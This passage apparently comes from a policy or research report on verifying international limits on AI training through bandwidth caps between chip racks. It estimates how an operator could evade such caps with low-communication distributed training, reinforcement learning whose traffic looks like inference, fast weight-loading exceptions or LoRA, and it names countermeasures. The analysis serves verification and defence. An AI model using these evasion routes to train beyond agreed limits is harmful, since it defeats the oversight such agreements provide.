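One rack working alone would take 20 times as long to finish the run as 20 racks with no bandwidth limit. Wherever the table gives more than 20, the operator would therefore gain nothing by connecting the racks. This rules out Covenant-72B's method for this run at any of the three lower limits. Under the 2024 assumption, the 20 racks would do the work of two and a half at a limit of 1.44 MB/s. Lucid's limit would not slow the run at all, which is consistent with its purpose of preventing only the training of models too large for one rack.

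These estimates are most sensitive to the number of steps between exchanges. If the racks exchanged Covenant-72B's compressed updates every 500 steps, as in the prototype's DiLoCo test, a limit of 1.44 MB/s would only about double the length of the run. But none of these experiments combined such strong compression with such rare exchanges in a large model. Lidin and colleagues note that even exchanging every 100 steps instead of every 30 makes the model worse.

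An evader would also have to coordinate many replicas. Google's tests used up to 16 and Covenant-72B up to 20, while Meta trained Llama with about 128. In Google's tests of a 2-billion-weight model, increasing the replicas from two to 16 lowered the average score on image tasks from 36.8 to 33.6, though text scores hardly changed. Researchers are working on this problem. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact averaging among all replicas with approximate mixing that keeps their differences small, so training depends less on every exchange succeeding.

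A limit of about 1 MB/s can still obstruct large pre-training runs, even those that use the best methods researchers have demonstrated at scale. The margin is much smaller than ordinary gradient traffic would suggest, and a verifier would have to revise the limit as serving and training change. Connections held to this limit are far slower than the internet links in MIRI's simulations of secret training, so those simulations are not evidence that the limit would fail.

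### Reinforcement learning is mostly inference

These calculations all concern pre-training, in which a model learns from existing text. Developers then improve the model further, often with reinforcement learning. The model generates answers to many problems, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle repeats with the new weights.

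Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that reinforcement learning involves a large amount of inference and only a small amount of conventional training. The chips that generate answers do the same work as in a commercial service. Their traffic is the same whether a user reads the answer or a program scores it, so even a very strict bandwidth limit can't separate the two uses.

The step that adjusts the weights produces gradients, but they can stay inside the pod. Suppose one rack adjusts the weights while many others generate answers. The training rack then needs to receive only text and scores. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as reading it in a prompt, so a rack running at full speed needs less text per second for training than for processing prompts. Any limit that leaves enough bandwidth for reading prompts at full speed therefore also lets in enough text for training.

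The new weights are the only large item that must cross the boundary. At 1.44 MB/s, sending DeepSeek-R1's weights at 8 bits each would take more than five days, which is a serious obstacle for an operator who wants to update the model every few minutes or hours.

But the exceptions for loading models weaken this protection. If the boundary lets data in quickly but not out, the racks that generate answers can receive new versions of the weights quickly, though the training rack would still have to send them out through its own slow connection. Scher and Thiergart's 48-hour switch is fast in both directions, so the racks could receive a new version every two days. A trusted loading server would prevent this if it accepted only versions approved in advance.

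The operator could also train fewer weights. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. If these amounted to 1% of DeepSeek-R1's weights, they would be about 13 GB at two bytes each and could cross a 1.44 MB/s connection in 2.6 hours. LoRA also reduces gradient traffic in the same proportion, which makes it easier to split a fine-tuning run over several pods.

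Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test either method. They leave open whether reinforcement learning under a bandwidth limit could make a model significantly more capable. The answer matters most for agreements that restrict more than pre-training. Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that governments might have to extend agreements to this later stage. Shavit's snapshots would be more useful for such an agreement, because they can show that the weights on a chip have changed.
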